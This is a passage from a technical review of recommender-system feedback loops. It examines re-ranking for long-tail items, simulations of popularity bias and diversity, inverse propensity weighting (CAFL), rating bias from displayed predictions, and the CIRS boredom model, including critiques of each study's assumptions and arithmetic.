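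Replacing one popular item with a long-tail item brings the divergence down to 0.41, and replacing a second brings it down to 0.24. With six long-tail items, an 80/20 list, it is 0.03. Most of the reward therefore comes from the first few items, and a low score for the next long-tail item can outweigh the small gain from closing the remaining gap. Unlike a simple bonus for long-tail items, calibration also penalises overshooting, so an even split would have a divergence of 0.08.

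Comparing all possible lists of 30 would take far too long, so re-rankers typically build a list by adding the best next item at each step. *Ordered Submodularity and its Applications to Diversifying Recommendations* (2022) shows that for a variant of this objective that Steck proposed, a list built this way can be far from the best one. A weak effect of calibration could therefore be due to the search procedure as well as the objective.

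### The fifty-round simulation

Holzleitner and colleagues used eight recommendation algorithms, two from each of four families, and a baseline that recommends the most popular items to everyone. Four of the eight matter most for the results. BPRMF is the factorization method under which popularity bias grew fastest in the simulation by Mansoury and colleagues. iALS is another factorization method, EASE$^R$ is a linear model, and Mult-VAE is a neural network that compresses a user's history and reconstructs it.

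In each round, the simulation retrains the algorithm, makes a list of 30 items for every user, and re-ranks the list if the run includes a remedy. Each user then picks one of the 30 items uniformly at random and gives it a rating drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The re-ranker's weight $w$ was 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. The results are averages over five repetitions.

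The simulation runs on four real datasets. Every user adds one item per round regardless of how long their history is, so 50 rounds change some datasets much more than others. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Dataset | Users | Items | Ratings at the start | Ratings per user | Simulated share after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100k | 887 | 822 | 52,764 | 59 | 46% |
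| MovieLens-1M | 5,949 | 2,810 | 571,531 | 96 | 34% |
| Epinions (product reviews) | 8,485 | 8,462 | 300,017 | 35 | 59% |
| Amazon Music | 10,631 | 8,594 | 104,546 | 10 | 84% |

By the fiftieth round, the MovieLens-1M recommender is still trained mainly on real people's choices, while the Amazon Music one is trained mainly on random picks from its own recommendation lists.

### What happened to the untreated recommenders

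Concentration eventually increased under almost every algorithm. Holzleitner and colleagues measured it with the Gini index, which is 0 if all items get equal exposure and approaches 1 if a few items get nearly all of it. The only exception they report was NeuMF, a neural method, on MovieLens-100k. Under the linear models, the number of different items recommended across all users also tended to shrink. iALS ended up the most accurate but covered relatively little of the catalogue. Mult-VAE covered much more, with medium to high accuracy.

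The average popularity of the recommended items also rose. Holzleitner and colleagues interpret this as growing popularity bias because it rose faster than it would have under random recommendations, which would add about two ratings per film per round on MovieLens-1M. That test is too lenient, because popularity can rise by more than two ratings per round without any change in how unequally the films are treated. If every film kept its share of all ratings, a film with 1,000 ratings would gain about ten per round and have 1,520 after 50 rounds. The rising Gini index is better evidence because it depends on shares, so it does not rise just because the dataset grows.

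Average popularity is also a poor guide to how often an algorithm recommends long-tail items. iALS recommended items of fairly low average popularity, yet on the two main datasets, MovieLens-1M and Epinions, it favoured items of middling popularity and almost never recommended one from the long tail. Abdollahpouri and colleagues had already warned that algorithms with similar average popularity can differ greatly in how many long-tail items they recommend.

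### What the re-rankers changed

On MovieLens-1M, both re-rankers lowered the average popularity of recommendations under BPRMF and EASE$^R$, and the reduction persisted throughout the run. Only weights of 0.6 and 0.8 had a notable effect. On Epinions, the effect on popularity was often small even at these weights, and Holzleitner and colleagues conclude that sparse datasets need other remedies.

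Both methods also put more long-tail items on the lists. xQuAD often added more than calibration did, and consistently so on MovieLens-100k and Amazon Music. Judging by the scales of the plots, lists on MovieLens-1M averaged at most two or three long-tail items out of 30 without re-ranking, and about eight with the best re-ranking.

These counts come from a measure misleadingly called average coverage of long-tail items. Abdollahpouri and colleagues introduced it to detect when all users get the same few long-tail items, but their formula only counts the long-tail items on each user's list and averages over users. If everyone got the same eight long-tail films, the result would be eight. Holzleitner and colleagues describe the measure as a fraction of the long tail, although their values go well above 1. Their other measures, total coverage and the Gini index, could show whether the re-rankers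 spread attention over more of the catalogue, but the paper plots those only for the untreated algorithms.

The simulation measures fairness by comparing how well the recommender recovers popular and long-tail items that users actually chose but that were left out of its training data. A smaller gap counts as fairer. Mult-VAE with xQuAD was the fairest combination on MovieLens-1M, Epinions and Amazon Music, while EASE$^R$ with xQuAD did better on MovieLens-100k. Mult-VAE was already comparatively fair without re-ranking, so the choice of algorithm explains part of that result. Under BPRMF on Epinions, fairness sometimes worsened over the rounds, and even strong re-ranking had limited effect.

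The earlier test by Abdollahpouri and colleagues suggests why sparse data are harder. They re-ranked lists of 100 candidates down to ten, once, without a feedback loop. They measured ranking accuracy with NDCG, which gives more credit for relevant items near the top of the list. On Epinions, a 10 per cent loss of accuracy brought around 15 per cent of the long tail into the recommendations. On MovieLens, a loss of about 0.2 per cent brought in at least as much. When an obscure item has only a few dozen ratings, the recommender rarely has enough evidence to give it a high score. A re-ranker then has to choose between a popular item with a high score and a long-tail item with a much lower one, as in the xQuAD example above but with a wider gap.

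### How much "lasting" means with random users

The re-rankers worked in every round because the simulation applied them in every round. It never switched them off halfway to test whether the retrained model had become less biased, so the results could reflect either a weaker feedback loop or repeated correction of the same bias. The underlying model might have improved, since it learned from more varied picks. Testing this would require comparing its lists before re-ranking with those of an untreated model in the same round.

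The choice model makes the correction look easier than it would be with real users. If six of the 30 items on a list are long-tail, then on average 20 per cent of picks are long-tail, regardless of the user's tastes or the items' positions on the list. The share set by the re-ranker therefore carries over directly into the training data. Real users could skip the unfamiliar items, and the next model would then learn to recommend them less.

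The simulated users also pick only from the recommender's suggestions, never from search or a friend's advice. *Exploring Longitudinal Effects of Session-based Recommendations* (2020), a simulation of music listening, makes the same assumption and states that it amplifies the observed effects. In the fifty-round runs, this assumption presumably amplifies both the bias without re-ranking and the change that a re-ranker makes to the data.

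The simulated ratings add no information about taste. Holzleitner and colleagues discarded real ratings below 4 and converted the rest to yes-or-no data. About half of the simulated ratings must also fall below 4, but the paper's calculation of popularity growth counts all of them, so the rating values appear to make no difference.

Re-ranking also can't reduce engagement in this simulation, because every user picks one item per round however bad the list is, and no user can get bored or leave. Accuracy is therefore the only possible measure of any harm from re-ranking, but the paper plots it only for the algorithms without re-ranking and refers to an online repository for the complete results. The paper itself doesn't show how the higher weights affect accuracy, although Abdollahpouri and colleagues found that accuracy fell as $\lambda$ rose.

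Even the accuracy figures would need careful interpretation, because the test data include simulated picks. Each round, the simulation randomly splits the current data into 80 per cent for training and 20 per cent for testing. By round 50 on Epinions, about 59 per cent of the test items are random picks from lists made by earlier versions of the same recommender. A retrained version will tend to give those items high scores again, which raises its measured accuracy even if it predicts people's preferences no better. The fairness measure has the same weakness. If xQuAD puts an obscure product on a user's list and the user picks it at random, the product can later appear in the test data as evidence of the user's interest in obscure products.

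Calibration's target can also move, because the procedure compares each list with the user's history, which grows with picks from earlier lists. Suppose a user's history starts at 70 per cent popular items and the re-ranker keeps giving her lists that are 80 per cent popular. After 50 picks in that proportion, the history of an average user would be 73 per cent popular on MovieLens-1M, 76 per cent on Epinions and 78 per cent on Amazon Music. Her list would seem better calibrated in the last round than in the first, although its mix had not changed. A re-ranker could avoid this by using only the original history, but then it would also ignore any real change of taste.

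Calibration also reproduces distortions that earlier recommendations introduced into a user's history. The film subscriber from the opening example, whose log overstates her liking for thrillers, would get calibrated lists that overstate it equally. Calibration can stop the recommender from exaggerating her recorded mix further, but it can't recover her actual preferences, because it relies on the same log.

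The fifty-round experiment shows that these re-rankers are still useful after repeated retraining on their own output, at least on fairly dense data. The base model could instead have come to favor popular items so strongly that no long-tail item scored high enough to benefit from the bonus, and something like this may have happened on Epinions. The improvement also may not reach everyone it is meant for. Holzleitner and colleagues cite a 2022 simulation by Akpinar and colleagues of contact recommendations on a professional network, in which fairness remedies improved the overall figures but minority groups remained at a disadvantage in the long run.

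### Diversity when users choose by taste

To see what diversity costs users, a simulation has to let them prefer some items to others. Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, did this with 1,000 users and a catalogue that started with ten items and grew by five in each of 100 rounds. They repeated the simulation 15 times for each recommender. Every item $i$ has a quality $q_i$ and a genre $g_i$, which is a position on a line. Each user $j$ has a favourite position $p_j$, which never changes. Her utility from an item is

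$$U(j,i) = q_i - |p_j - g_i|.$$

If one item is two units further from a user's taste than another, its quality must be two points higher for her to like it equally. Item qualities vary around 100 with a standard deviation of about 3.2, and genres and tastes vary around 0 with the same standard deviation, so both quality and taste affect which items she prefers.

Users see only noisy versions of an item's quality and genre. The recommender adds a signal to each item, for example the number of people who have already consumed it. The user combines this signal with her own estimates and chooses the unconsumed item whose estimated utility is highest. She learns how much weight to give the signal in ten training worlds, where the simulation reveals the true utilities. Unlike the users in the fifty-round simulation, she can learn to ignore an uninformative recommendation.

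Anwar and colleagues measure two kinds of diversity. Intra-user diversity is the variance of the genres each person consumes, averaged across people. Inter-user diversity is the variance of people's average genres. For example, if one user watches films with genre values of −4 and −2 and another watches films at 2 and 4, their averages are −3 and 3, so inter-user diversity is 9 and intra-user diversity is 1. If both switch to blockbusters at −1 and 1, they watch the same genres and inter-user diversity falls to 0, but intra-user diversity stays at 1 because neither user's range has widened.

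The recommenders based on past consumption drew everyone towards the middle of the genre range, where most users were and most consumption therefore took place. On average, the breadth of each person's consumption stayed almost the same. People with unusual tastes moved furthest from what they liked.

Anwar and colleagues then tried two recommenders designed for diversity. The first, "binned consumption-based recommendation", compares an item's consumption count only with those of items in similar genres. If films in a popular genre average 300 viewers with a standard deviation of 100, a film with 350 viewers is half a standard deviation above average and gets a signal of 0.5. In a niche genre with an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 10, a film with 40 viewers gets a signal of 2. The signal no longer favours popular genres but still indicates quality, because better films attract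 more viewers within their genre.

Compared with no recommendations, it widened the range each user consumed and reduced the differences between users. Utility stayed close to that under the ordinary consumption-based recommenders. Users consumed items further from their favourite genres than they did without recommendations, but the higher quality of those items compensated for this.

The second design, "skewed top pick recommendation", ranks items by the user's estimate of quality multiplied by $|g_i|$, the distance of the genre from the middle, and marks the top quarter as recommended. This increased both kinds of diversity, but average utility was only about as high as with no recommendations, and quality was much lower than under the first design.

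The formula explains much of this. Estimated qualities mostly lie within 10 per cent of each other, while distances from the middle differ many times over. An item of quality 96 at position 5 scores 480, and one of quality 104 at position 2 scores 208, so the worse item gets the mark. For a user whose taste is at 0, the marked item has a utility of 91 and the other 102. The recommender also uses the user's own quality estimates, so she learns nothing new about quality from the mark. When Anwar and colleagues increased the emphasis on niche genres far enough, users began to ignore the recommendations, and consumption returned to the pattern seen without recommendations.

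So in this simulation, how much was lost by adding diversity depended on whether the diverse recommendations still helped users find good items. By that criterion, xQuAD should resemble the first design more than the second, because its bonus is the same for all long-tail items at any given step and the recommender's own score still determines which of them gets the place. This holds only to the extent that the scores for obscure items are reliable, so the problem of sparse data applies here too.

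In their experiment, Anwar and colleagues did not re-rank lists or retrain a standard recommender on a real dataset, and their users interpret signals unusually well because those users have trained on true utilities. They report consumption over the whole run, which can hide a round-to-round decline like the one *The Diversity Paradox revisited* found. The qualitative results did hold for other parameter values and for populations with two clusters of taste.

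A more realistic test would run xQuAD or calibration on real data with users who choose by taste. Part of this setup already exists. In *Simulating the Impact of Recommender Systems*, Hazrati, Elahi and Ricci (2020) used real ratings up to a certain date to simulate users' choices month by month afterwards, and measured the utility, diversity and popularity of those choices. The diversity of choices depended heavily on how much of the catalogue users already knew. If this also holds for re-ranking, changing the recommendation list should most affect users who know few items outside it, such as those in the fifty-round simulation, who know none.

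Adding users' tastes to the choice model would not by itself make the prediction of this drawback reliable. Hazrati and Ricci observe in *Learning Choice Models for Simulating Users' Interactions with Recommender Systems* that nobody had shown that any proposed choice model produces choices close to those people actually make.

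## Reweighting the training data to undo the recommender's own influence

Inverse propensity weighting tries to correct a user's log, which calibration uses unchanged. It gives more weight to ratings that the recommender was less likely to collect, so a film rating from someone who seldom sees films of that kind also represents similar people who never saw the film. Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, adapted this method to recommenders that keep retraining on their own output.

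### How the weights work

Suppose a film has 100 potential viewers. Fifty are fans who would rate it 5 and the other fifty would rate it 2, so the true average is 3.5. The recommender already has some idea of who the fans are. It shows the film to each fan with a probability of 0.9 and to each of the others with a probability of 0.1. On average it collects 45 fives and 5 twos, and their plain average is far too high:

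$$\frac{45\times5 + 5\times2}{50} = 4.7.$$

The weighted estimate divides each rating by the propensity of the person who gave it, adds up the results and divides by the number of potential viewers:

$$\frac{1}{100}\left(\frac{45\times5}{0.9} + \frac{5\times2}{0.1}\right) = \frac{250+100}{100} = 3.5.$$

Each rating of two now counts ten times and each rating of five about 1.1 times. A viewer with propensity $p$ and rating $r$ contributes $r/p$ if she sees the film and nothing if she doesn't, so her average contribution is $p \times r/p = r$ for any $p$ above zero.

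The estimate is right on average, but small propensities make any single estimate erratic. Suppose the recommender shows the film to each of the non-fans with a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.1. In about 60 per cent of cases none of them sees it, and the estimate is around 2.5. In 31 per cent one of them does, and her rating raises the estimate to around 4.5. In the remaining 9 per cent two or more see it, and the estimate is typically 6.5 or higher on a scale that ends at 5. The average is still 3.5, but the standard deviation is 1.4, compared with 0.44 at the original propensities. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) mentions this variance as a known problem of the method, along with the method's dependence on how well the propensities are estimated.

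A common alternative is to fill the gaps with guesses. *BPL* (2025), a paper on debiased training, describes this as data imputation, and describes "doubly robust" methods as a combination of imputation and weighting. In the film example, a doubly robust estimate starts from a guess $\hat r_u$ for every viewer and uses the weights only to correct the guesses:

$$\frac{1}{100}\sum_u\left[\hat r_u + \frac{o_u}{p_u}\,(r_u-\hat r_u)\right],$$

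where $o_u$ is 1 if viewer $u$ saw the film and 0 otherwise. Suppose the guesses are 5 for fans, which is correct, and 3 for the others, which is one too high. With a propensity of 0.01 for non-fans, the estimate is 4 if none of them sees the film, 3 if one does and 2 if two do. The average is again 3.5, but the standard deviation falls to 0.7, because the large weights now multiply an error of 1 instead of a rating of 2.

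### Weighting inside the loop

Krauth and colleagues call their method causal adjustment for feedback loops (CAFL). They begin by unrolling the loop into a chain, with a separate copy of each variable for every round:

$$A_1 \to R_1 \to \hat\Theta_1 \to A_2 \to R_2 \to \hat\Theta_2 \to \cdots$$

At step $s$, the recommender shows the items $A_s$, and users give them ratings $R_s$. The recommender then refits its estimates of users and items, $\hat\Theta_s$, to all the data so far and uses them to set each item's odds of appearing at the next step. The users' true preferences $\Theta$ influence every $R_s$, but nobody observes them.

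Ordinary retraining pools the ratings from all rounds and wrongly treats each round as an independent sample. The tastes behind a user's ratings in round 1 also affect her ratings in round 2 and, through $\hat\Theta_1$, what she sees in round 2. The fans in the film example had a propensity of 0.9 because their earlier ratings had revealed that they were fans.

A recommender should learn how users would respond to recommendations chosen independently of its own estimates, which causal inference writes as $P(R_s \mid \text{do}(A_s=a))$. This differs from the distribution of logged responses, $P(R_s \mid A_s=a)$, because the users who were shown an item are mostly those the model predicted would like it.

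The platform can nevertheless work out the first quantity from the log, because $\hat\Theta_{s-1}$ is the only cause of $A_s$ in the unrolled graph. Given the previous model's estimates, chance determines which users see a film, with odds the platform set itself. Two users with the same odds may differ in taste, but that difference doesn't affect which of them sees the film. The platform therefore needs no other information about its users to compute the weights. A rival method that Pan and colleagues published in 2021 needs the overall probability of observing each item at each step, which a platform can estimate only after collecting data for a long time.

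The training objective is then the usual one with a weight on each rating:

$$\hat\Theta_t=\arg\max_\Theta\;\sum_{s=1}^{t}\;\sum_{(u,i)\text{ shown at }s}\frac{\log P_\Theta(R_{s,ui})}{P(A_{s,ui}=1\mid\hat\Theta_{s-1})}.$$

For matrix factorization, this means weighting each prediction's squared error by one over the propensity. Most models that minimise a loss summed over ratings can use the same weights.

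(There is a small slip in the paper here. It presents the formula as an unbiased estimate of an objective in which frequent recommendations count for more than rare ones. The derivation has a factor for that frequency in the numerator, but the final formula leaves it out, so every combination of user and item counts equally. That is arguably the better target for a recommender that has to judge items it rarely shows.)

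The weights are defined only if every item has some chance of being shown to every user, whatever the previous model inferred, a condition statisticians call positivity. A service that sorts films by score and always displays the top twenty violates it, because those films have a propensity of 1 and all the others have a propensity of 0. So although Krauth and colleagues present CAFL as a way to avoid fully random recommendations, which create no feedback loop, it still needs some randomness in what users are shown.

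The final formula also assumes that users rate every recommended item. On a real service, people choose which films to watch and rate, and the platform doesn't know how likely they are to do so. If only half of the non-fans who saw the film rated it, the weighted data would contain two ratings of 5 for every rating of 2, and a model fitted to that data would predict an average of 4.0 instead of 3.5.

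### Items that users see only once

Many services never recommend a film again once the user has watched it, so its propensity is zero in every later round. This violates positivity even if the recommender is otherwise quite random. Krauth and colleagues use the old rating in place of the responses that the recommender can no longer collect. They prove that the estimate stays unbiased under three assumptions: recommending one item does not affect the ratings of others at the same step, the response to an item has the same distribution at every step, and each item had a non-zero chance of being recommended to each user at some step.

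Take the simplest case, with one recommendation per step and $N$ possible pairs of user and item. A rating that the recommender collected at step $s$ with propensity $p$ has, at the current step $t$, the weight

$$W = \frac{N}{N-s}\left[(t-s) + \frac{N-t}{N-s+1}\cdot\frac{1}{p}\right].$$

The term with $1/p$ is the ordinary propensity weight. The term $t-s$ is the number of steps for which the old rating has been used as a substitute. The other factors correct for the shrinking pool of pairs and make every weight equal to $N$ when recommendations are random.

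For example, suppose there are 10 users and 10 items, so $N=100$, and take a rating from step 10. A random recommender would have picked that pair with a probability of 1/91, or about 0.011. The table shows how the rating's weight would change if the actual recommender had been more likely than that to pick the pair, with a propensity of 0.05, or less likely, with a propensity of 0.002.

| Current step | Weight of a favoured pair | Weight of a neglected pair | Ratio |
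|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 549 | 25 |
| 50 | 57 | 350 | 6.2 |
| 90 | 91 | 150 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 |

By step 100 every user has rated every item, so there is no selection bias left to correct and the weights are equal. The extreme weights that make ordinary propensity weighting unstable therefore shrink as users rate more of the catalogue. On a service with millions of items, they would hardly shrink, because each user sees only a tiny part of the catalogue.

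### Results over many rounds

Krauth and colleagues tested CAFL in two environments from RecLab, a simulation framework. The first, beta-rank-v1, reimplements Chaney and colleagues' simulator. The second, ml100k-v1, represents each user and each item with 100 numbers obtained by fitting matrix factorization to the MovieLens 100K ratings.

In both environments, they compared three versions of a matrix factorization recommender. Feedback retrains on the ratings of its own recommendations without correction, and CAFL does the same with the weights. Uniform also makes its own recommendations but trains on the ratings of randomly chosen items. A simulator can produce those ratings without showing anyone the items, which no real platform can do. Since Uniform uses the same model on data without a loop, the gap between Feedback and Uniform measures the effect of the loop separately from the model's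 quirks. Each result is an average over ten runs, and the test set was 100,000 random user-item pairs that the recommenders could not recommend.

CAFL predicted ratings more accurately than Feedback in both environments and also ranked items more accurately. Uniform was better still in most cases, which Krauth and colleagues expected because it effectively has more data to train on. In the film example, for instance, the 50 weighted ratings carry about as much information as 18 equally weighted ones, by a standard rule of thumb that divides the squared sum of the weights by the sum of their squares.

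The results for homogenization were mixed. Krauth and colleagues measured it as the average Jaccard index between the recommendations of every pair of users, minus the same average for a recommender that knows the true preferences. In ml100k-v1, Feedback made users' recommendations more alike than Uniform did, and CAFL reduced the similarity. In beta-rank-v1, Feedback made recommendations less alike than Uniform did, and CAFL increased the similarity.

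This is surprising because beta-rank-v1 copies the simulator in which Chaney and colleagues found that retraining homogenizes users. But Chaney and colleagues compared what users consumed under repeated training and one-time training, while Krauth and colleagues compared what the recommender recommended when trained on its own data and on random data. Krauth and colleagues suggest that the model's built-in tendencies and the amount of data can affect homogenization more than the loop does. A model with patchy data may make different mistakes for different users, which makes their recommendations less alike, and better data may remove some of these differences. In any case, a platform that corrects its data can't count on getting more varied recommendations.

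Another experiment compared CAFL with earlier corrections on a benchmark by Pan and colleagues, with 3,000 users and 1,000 items. At each step, every user received one item she had not seen. The simulation scored items using her past ratings and the similarity between items, and the 100 highest-scoring items were ten times as likely to be chosen as the rest. Krauth and colleagues trained a neural version of matrix factorization on the first 20 ratings per user and tested it on 20 randomly chosen unseen items per user. They repeated the simulation ten times.

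| Correction | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.001 | 1.087 |
| Weights inversely proportional to an item's popularity | 1.990 | 1.080 |
| Poisson factorization, a different kind of model | 1.945 | 1.065 |
| The method of Pan and colleagues | 1.896 | 1.042 |
| CAFL | 1.818 | 1.015 |

CAFL reduced the squared error by 9 per cent compared with no correction and by 4 per cent compared with the best earlier method. It is hard to tell how much that matters to a user. Krauth and colleagues drew the ratings from a beta distribution, which only produces values between 0 and 1, but the reported errors seem too large for that scale. They presumably converted the ratings to a wider scale, such as five stars.

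The benchmark's conditions also favour weighting. At the start, the top 100 items have a combined share of 1,000 out of 1,900, so 47 per cent of what users see comes from outside their top 100, and no propensity is more than ten times another at the same step. Real recommendation lists are far more selective, which would bring back the instability of the film example. The score, rather than the model under test, determines what users see, so the benchmark measures how well each method corrects skewed data but doesn't test what would happen if the corrected model selected the next round's data. Only the two RecLab environments can provide that evidence. None of these experiments measures engagement.

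The theory also does not fully match the benchmark, because the formula for $W$ assumes one recommendation per step and the benchmark makes 3,000, one for each user. Krauth and colleagues do not explain in the main text how they adapted the weights.

### Collecting the missing ratings

Reweighting can only amplify ratings that exist. When the propensity in the film example is 0.01, 60 per cent of runs have no ratings from non-fans. Raising the propensity to 0.1 would reduce the standard deviation of the estimate from 1.4 to 0.44, but it would also mean showing the film to four or five more people who won't like it.

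Sun, Khenissi and colleagues (2019), in *Debiasing the Human-Recommender System Feedback Loop in Collaborative Filtering*, combined the two approaches. They trained matrix factorization with propensity weights and added active learning, in which the system chooses some items for what it can learn from the user's response. They also proposed a version of matrix factorization that accounts for a user's blind spot, the items that the recommender would otherwise keep from her. They tracked the system's predictions and the popularity distribution of items over time. Weighting alone removed some of the bias, and weighting with active learning removed more. This fits the arithmetic above and suggests that exploration and reweighting work better together than separately. Unlike showing items at random, active learning can concentrate the unwelcome displays where there is the least data.

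Khenissi and Nasraoui (2020), two of the same researchers, later developed another debiasing strategy and a protocol for simulating the loop from a real dataset. In their review, Stoecker and colleagues classify the strategy as regularisation, which means it adds a penalty to the training objective.

Few studies have tested reweighting over repeated rounds. Only five of the 24 studies in the review use it, three in simulation, one on live users and one in both settings. Three of the five report only performance, not fairness. The review omits CAFL and the 2019 paper by Sun and colleagues, so its count is too low, but probably not by a factor of ten. The newer *Modeling Bias Evolution in Fashion Recommender Systems* (2025) simulates how biases in the data, the algorithm's design and users' behaviour affect one another over time. In that model, rebalancing the data and regularising the algorithm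 helped only to an extent.

### When responses change

CAFL's treatment of items that users see only once assumes that responses are stable, and it relies on this assumption more as a run goes on. In the example with 100 pairs, using the old rating as a stand-in contributes 89 of the favoured pair's 91 units of weight at step 90, and 89 of the neglected pair's 150. If the film subscriber gave a documentary a 5 in January but lost interest in documentaries by the summer, CAFL would keep adding weight to that 5 as if she would still give it.

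The causal graph has no arrow from recommendations to later preferences, so it leaves out preference shifts. If items can be shown repeatedly, the weighting within a single round would still be valid with such an arrow added, because the previous model's estimates would still be the only cause of what the recommender shows. The weighting would give an unbiased picture of how users respond now, but earlier recommendations would already have shaped their preferences. A subscriber who had come to prefer thrillers after a month of being shown them would correctly appear as a thriller fan.

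Krauth and colleagues sketch a version for changing preferences, in which a user's list of numbers becomes a function of time, $g(t,\theta_u)$, such as a neural network. None of their reported experiments test it. The sketch is also hard to reconcile with their theorem for items shown only once, because the proof needs stable responses. Even if it worked, a function of time could describe how a user's tastes drifted but not why, so a platform could not use it to work out how the same user would have changed under different recommendations.

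Changes in taste can be hard to detect from ratings. *It Is Different When Items Are Older* (2021), a study of film ratings, points out that an ageing film's average rating can stay level while people's true liking for it falls, because people mostly rate films they like.

### Ratings that echo the prediction

Propensity weighting corrects how often each kind of rating appears in the data. It assumes that the ratings are honest reports, but there is experimental evidence against this. Many services display a predicted rating next to each item, and Adomavicius and colleagues review experiments in which researchers secretly raised or lowered that prediction. Shifting it by one star moved the ratings people gave after watching or listening by about 0.35 stars in the same direction. The effect occurred with films, television shows, songs and jokes, and even when people rated the item immediately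 afterwards. It may extend beyond ratings, since in experiments with songs, adding a star to the prediction raised the price participants were willing to pay by almost 20 per cent. Adomavicius and colleagues call this "preference pollution".

Suppose a subscriber would rate a film 3 on her own, but the service shows her a prediction of 4. She will report about 3.35. If the service shows a similarly inflated prediction to everyone who sees the film, all their ratings will be too high, and so will any weighted average of them.

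Retraining can make this worse. Suppose that in every round the model's predictions are half a star higher than the ratings it learned from. The displayed prediction then settles at $0.5/(1-0.35) = 0.77$ stars above the truth, and the ratings users report settle at 0.27 stars above it. If the pull of the displayed prediction were twice as strong, at 0.7, the reported ratings would settle at 1.17 stars above the truth, more than four times as far.

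Zhou, Zhang and Adomavicius (2024), in *Longitudinal Impact of Preference Biases on Recommender Systems' Performance*, simulated this process with more realistic recommenders and also found that large biases did disproportionately more damage than small ones. Over time, the biased ratings made predictions less accurate and the items users consumed less relevant and less diverse. The harm was greater for less popular items and for items with less distinctive content.

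Zhou and colleagues also tried to remove the bias afterwards and concluded that historical ratings alone are unlikely to be enough. For example, the subscriber's 3.35 could come from someone whose true rating is 3.35 and who saw an accurate prediction, or from someone whose true rating is 3 and who saw a prediction of 4. A record of the displayed predictions would separate the two cases, because $(3.35-0.35\times4)/0.65 = 3$, provided that the pull really is 0.35 for this user. Both debiasing methods that Zhou and colleagues propose use additional information that a platform can collect. An earlier paper by Adomavicius and three co-authors, *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems*, explored an algorithm that adjusts the submitted ratings.

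The bias from displaying predicted ratings seems easier to prevent than to correct. Adomavicius and colleagues tested seven ways to display these ratings. None removed the bias entirely, though graphical displays reduced it when users answered on a numerical scale. Lists of top recommendations without predicted ratings produced no discernible bias. A service that shows only such a list therefore probably avoids this bias, but its choice of items still causes the skew that propensity weighting addresses.

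### Accurate data and the incentive to change users

CAFL changes only how a recommender estimates preferences. Krauth and colleagues say the platform can still choose its recommendations to maximise expected ratings, consumption or something else, so a long-horizon recommender would keep its incentive to change users. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, users had actually become easier to please, so more accurate estimates would not have removed the extra engagement. Better estimates could even help such a recommender identify more reliably which items change which users' preferences.

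A myopic recommender is unsafe even with perfect data. In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, the Oracle had the user's true interests as data and still drove some of those interests to extremes. Reweighting could not have improved its information.

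## Limiting repeated exposure when simulated users leave out of boredom

A log can also misrepresent a user's taste when she is tired of something she likes. If the film subscriber turns off her tenth thriller of the week after twenty minutes, she may still like thrillers. Propensity weights would not correct this, because they adjust for how likely the service was to show her the film, not for what she had watched before. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022) built *CIRS*, a recommender that estimates boredom separately from interest, and tested it on simulated users who leave when recommendations become repetitive. Because these users can leave, variety can raise engagement, which it could not do in the fifty-round test of re-ranking, where every user stayed to the end.

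### Separating interest from boredom

CIRS stands for "counterfactual interactive recommender system". It models a user's satisfaction with an item as her lasting interest, divided by a factor that grows with her exposure to similar items:

$$\hat r = \frac{\hat y_{ui}}{1+e_t(u,i)}, \qquad e_t(u,i) = \alpha_u\,\beta_i\sum_{l}\exp\left(-\frac{t-t_l}{\tau}\,\text{dist}(i,i_l)\right).$$

The interest $\hat y_{ui}$ comes from DeepFM, a standard neural network for predicting responses to recommendations. The sum covers the items $i_l$ the user has already seen in the session, at times $t_l$. An earlier item adds almost 1 if it is very recent or very similar, and almost nothing if it is both old and different. The number $\alpha_u$ measures how easily the user gets bored, $\beta_i$ how quickly users tire of the item, and $\tau$ how slowly the effect fades. When Gao and colleagues fitted the model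 to video data, $\alpha_u$ was larger for more active users and $\beta_i$ was larger for more popular videos.

Suppose the subscriber watches 40 per cent of a thriller after enough similar films to make $e_t = 1$. The model estimates an interest of 0.8, whereas a model without the boredom term would estimate 0.4. A single viewing can't show which estimate is right. The model has to compare reactions at different levels of exposure, so its estimates depend on the formula being roughly correct.

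One detail of the formula looks wrong. It multiplies time by distance, so an earlier item with a distance of zero adds 1 to the sum no matter how long ago the user saw it. Boredom with exactly the same kind of content therefore never fades within a session.

After fitting this user model to the logs, Gao and colleagues used it to train a reinforcement-learning algorithm that recommends one item at a time. The model recalculates $e_t$ from the algorithm's own recommendations, multiplies it by 10 and uses the resulting satisfaction as the reward. The estimate is counterfactual because it predicts how the user would react after a sequence of items she never saw. With $\alpha_u\beta_i = 0.05$, for example, a video with an interest of 0.8 gives a reward of 0.8 at the start of a session, 0.53 after one video of exactly the same kind and 0.4 after two. Spacing similar videos out can therefore raise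 the session's total reward, which the algorithm is trained to maximise.

### The test environments and their quitting rules

One of the two test environments, KuaiEnv, uses recorded user reactions instead of predicted ones. *KuaiRec* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes its data, which come from the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou. The researchers selected 1,411 users and 3,327 videos that many of these users had already watched. Over 15 days, they inserted the videos each user had not yet watched into that user's feed. The resulting table covers 99.6 per cent of user-video pairs, and most of the missing pairs involve creators the user had blocked. A separate set of 12.5 million views by 7,176 users serves as training data. Gao and colleagues admit that selecting for high coverage favours popular videos.

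KuaiEnv uses the watched share of a video as the user's interest in it and keeps that interest constant. Each user got through more than 3,000 videos in about two months, so if repetition makes people watch less, the recorded shares already include some boredom.

The other environment, VirtualTaobao, is a program trained to imitate shoppers on the online marketplace Taobao. It represents each item as 27 numbers between 0 and 1 and returns a reward from 0 to 10.

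Since neither environment had users who get bored, Gao and colleagues added rules that end the session:

- In VirtualTaobao, the user leaves if the new item is closer than $d_Q$ to any of the last $N$ items. The main test used $d_Q = 3$ and $N = 5$.
- In KuaiEnv, the user leaves if more than $n_Q$ of the last $N$ videos share at least one tag with the new one. Each video has between one and four of 31 tags, such as sports. The main test used $n_Q = 1$ and $N = 1$.

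Under the second rule, the user presumably leaves whenever a video shares a tag with the one just before it. Taken literally, the rule would never end a session, because it requires a shared tag with "more than one" of a single video. The recommendation that triggers the exit earns no reward.

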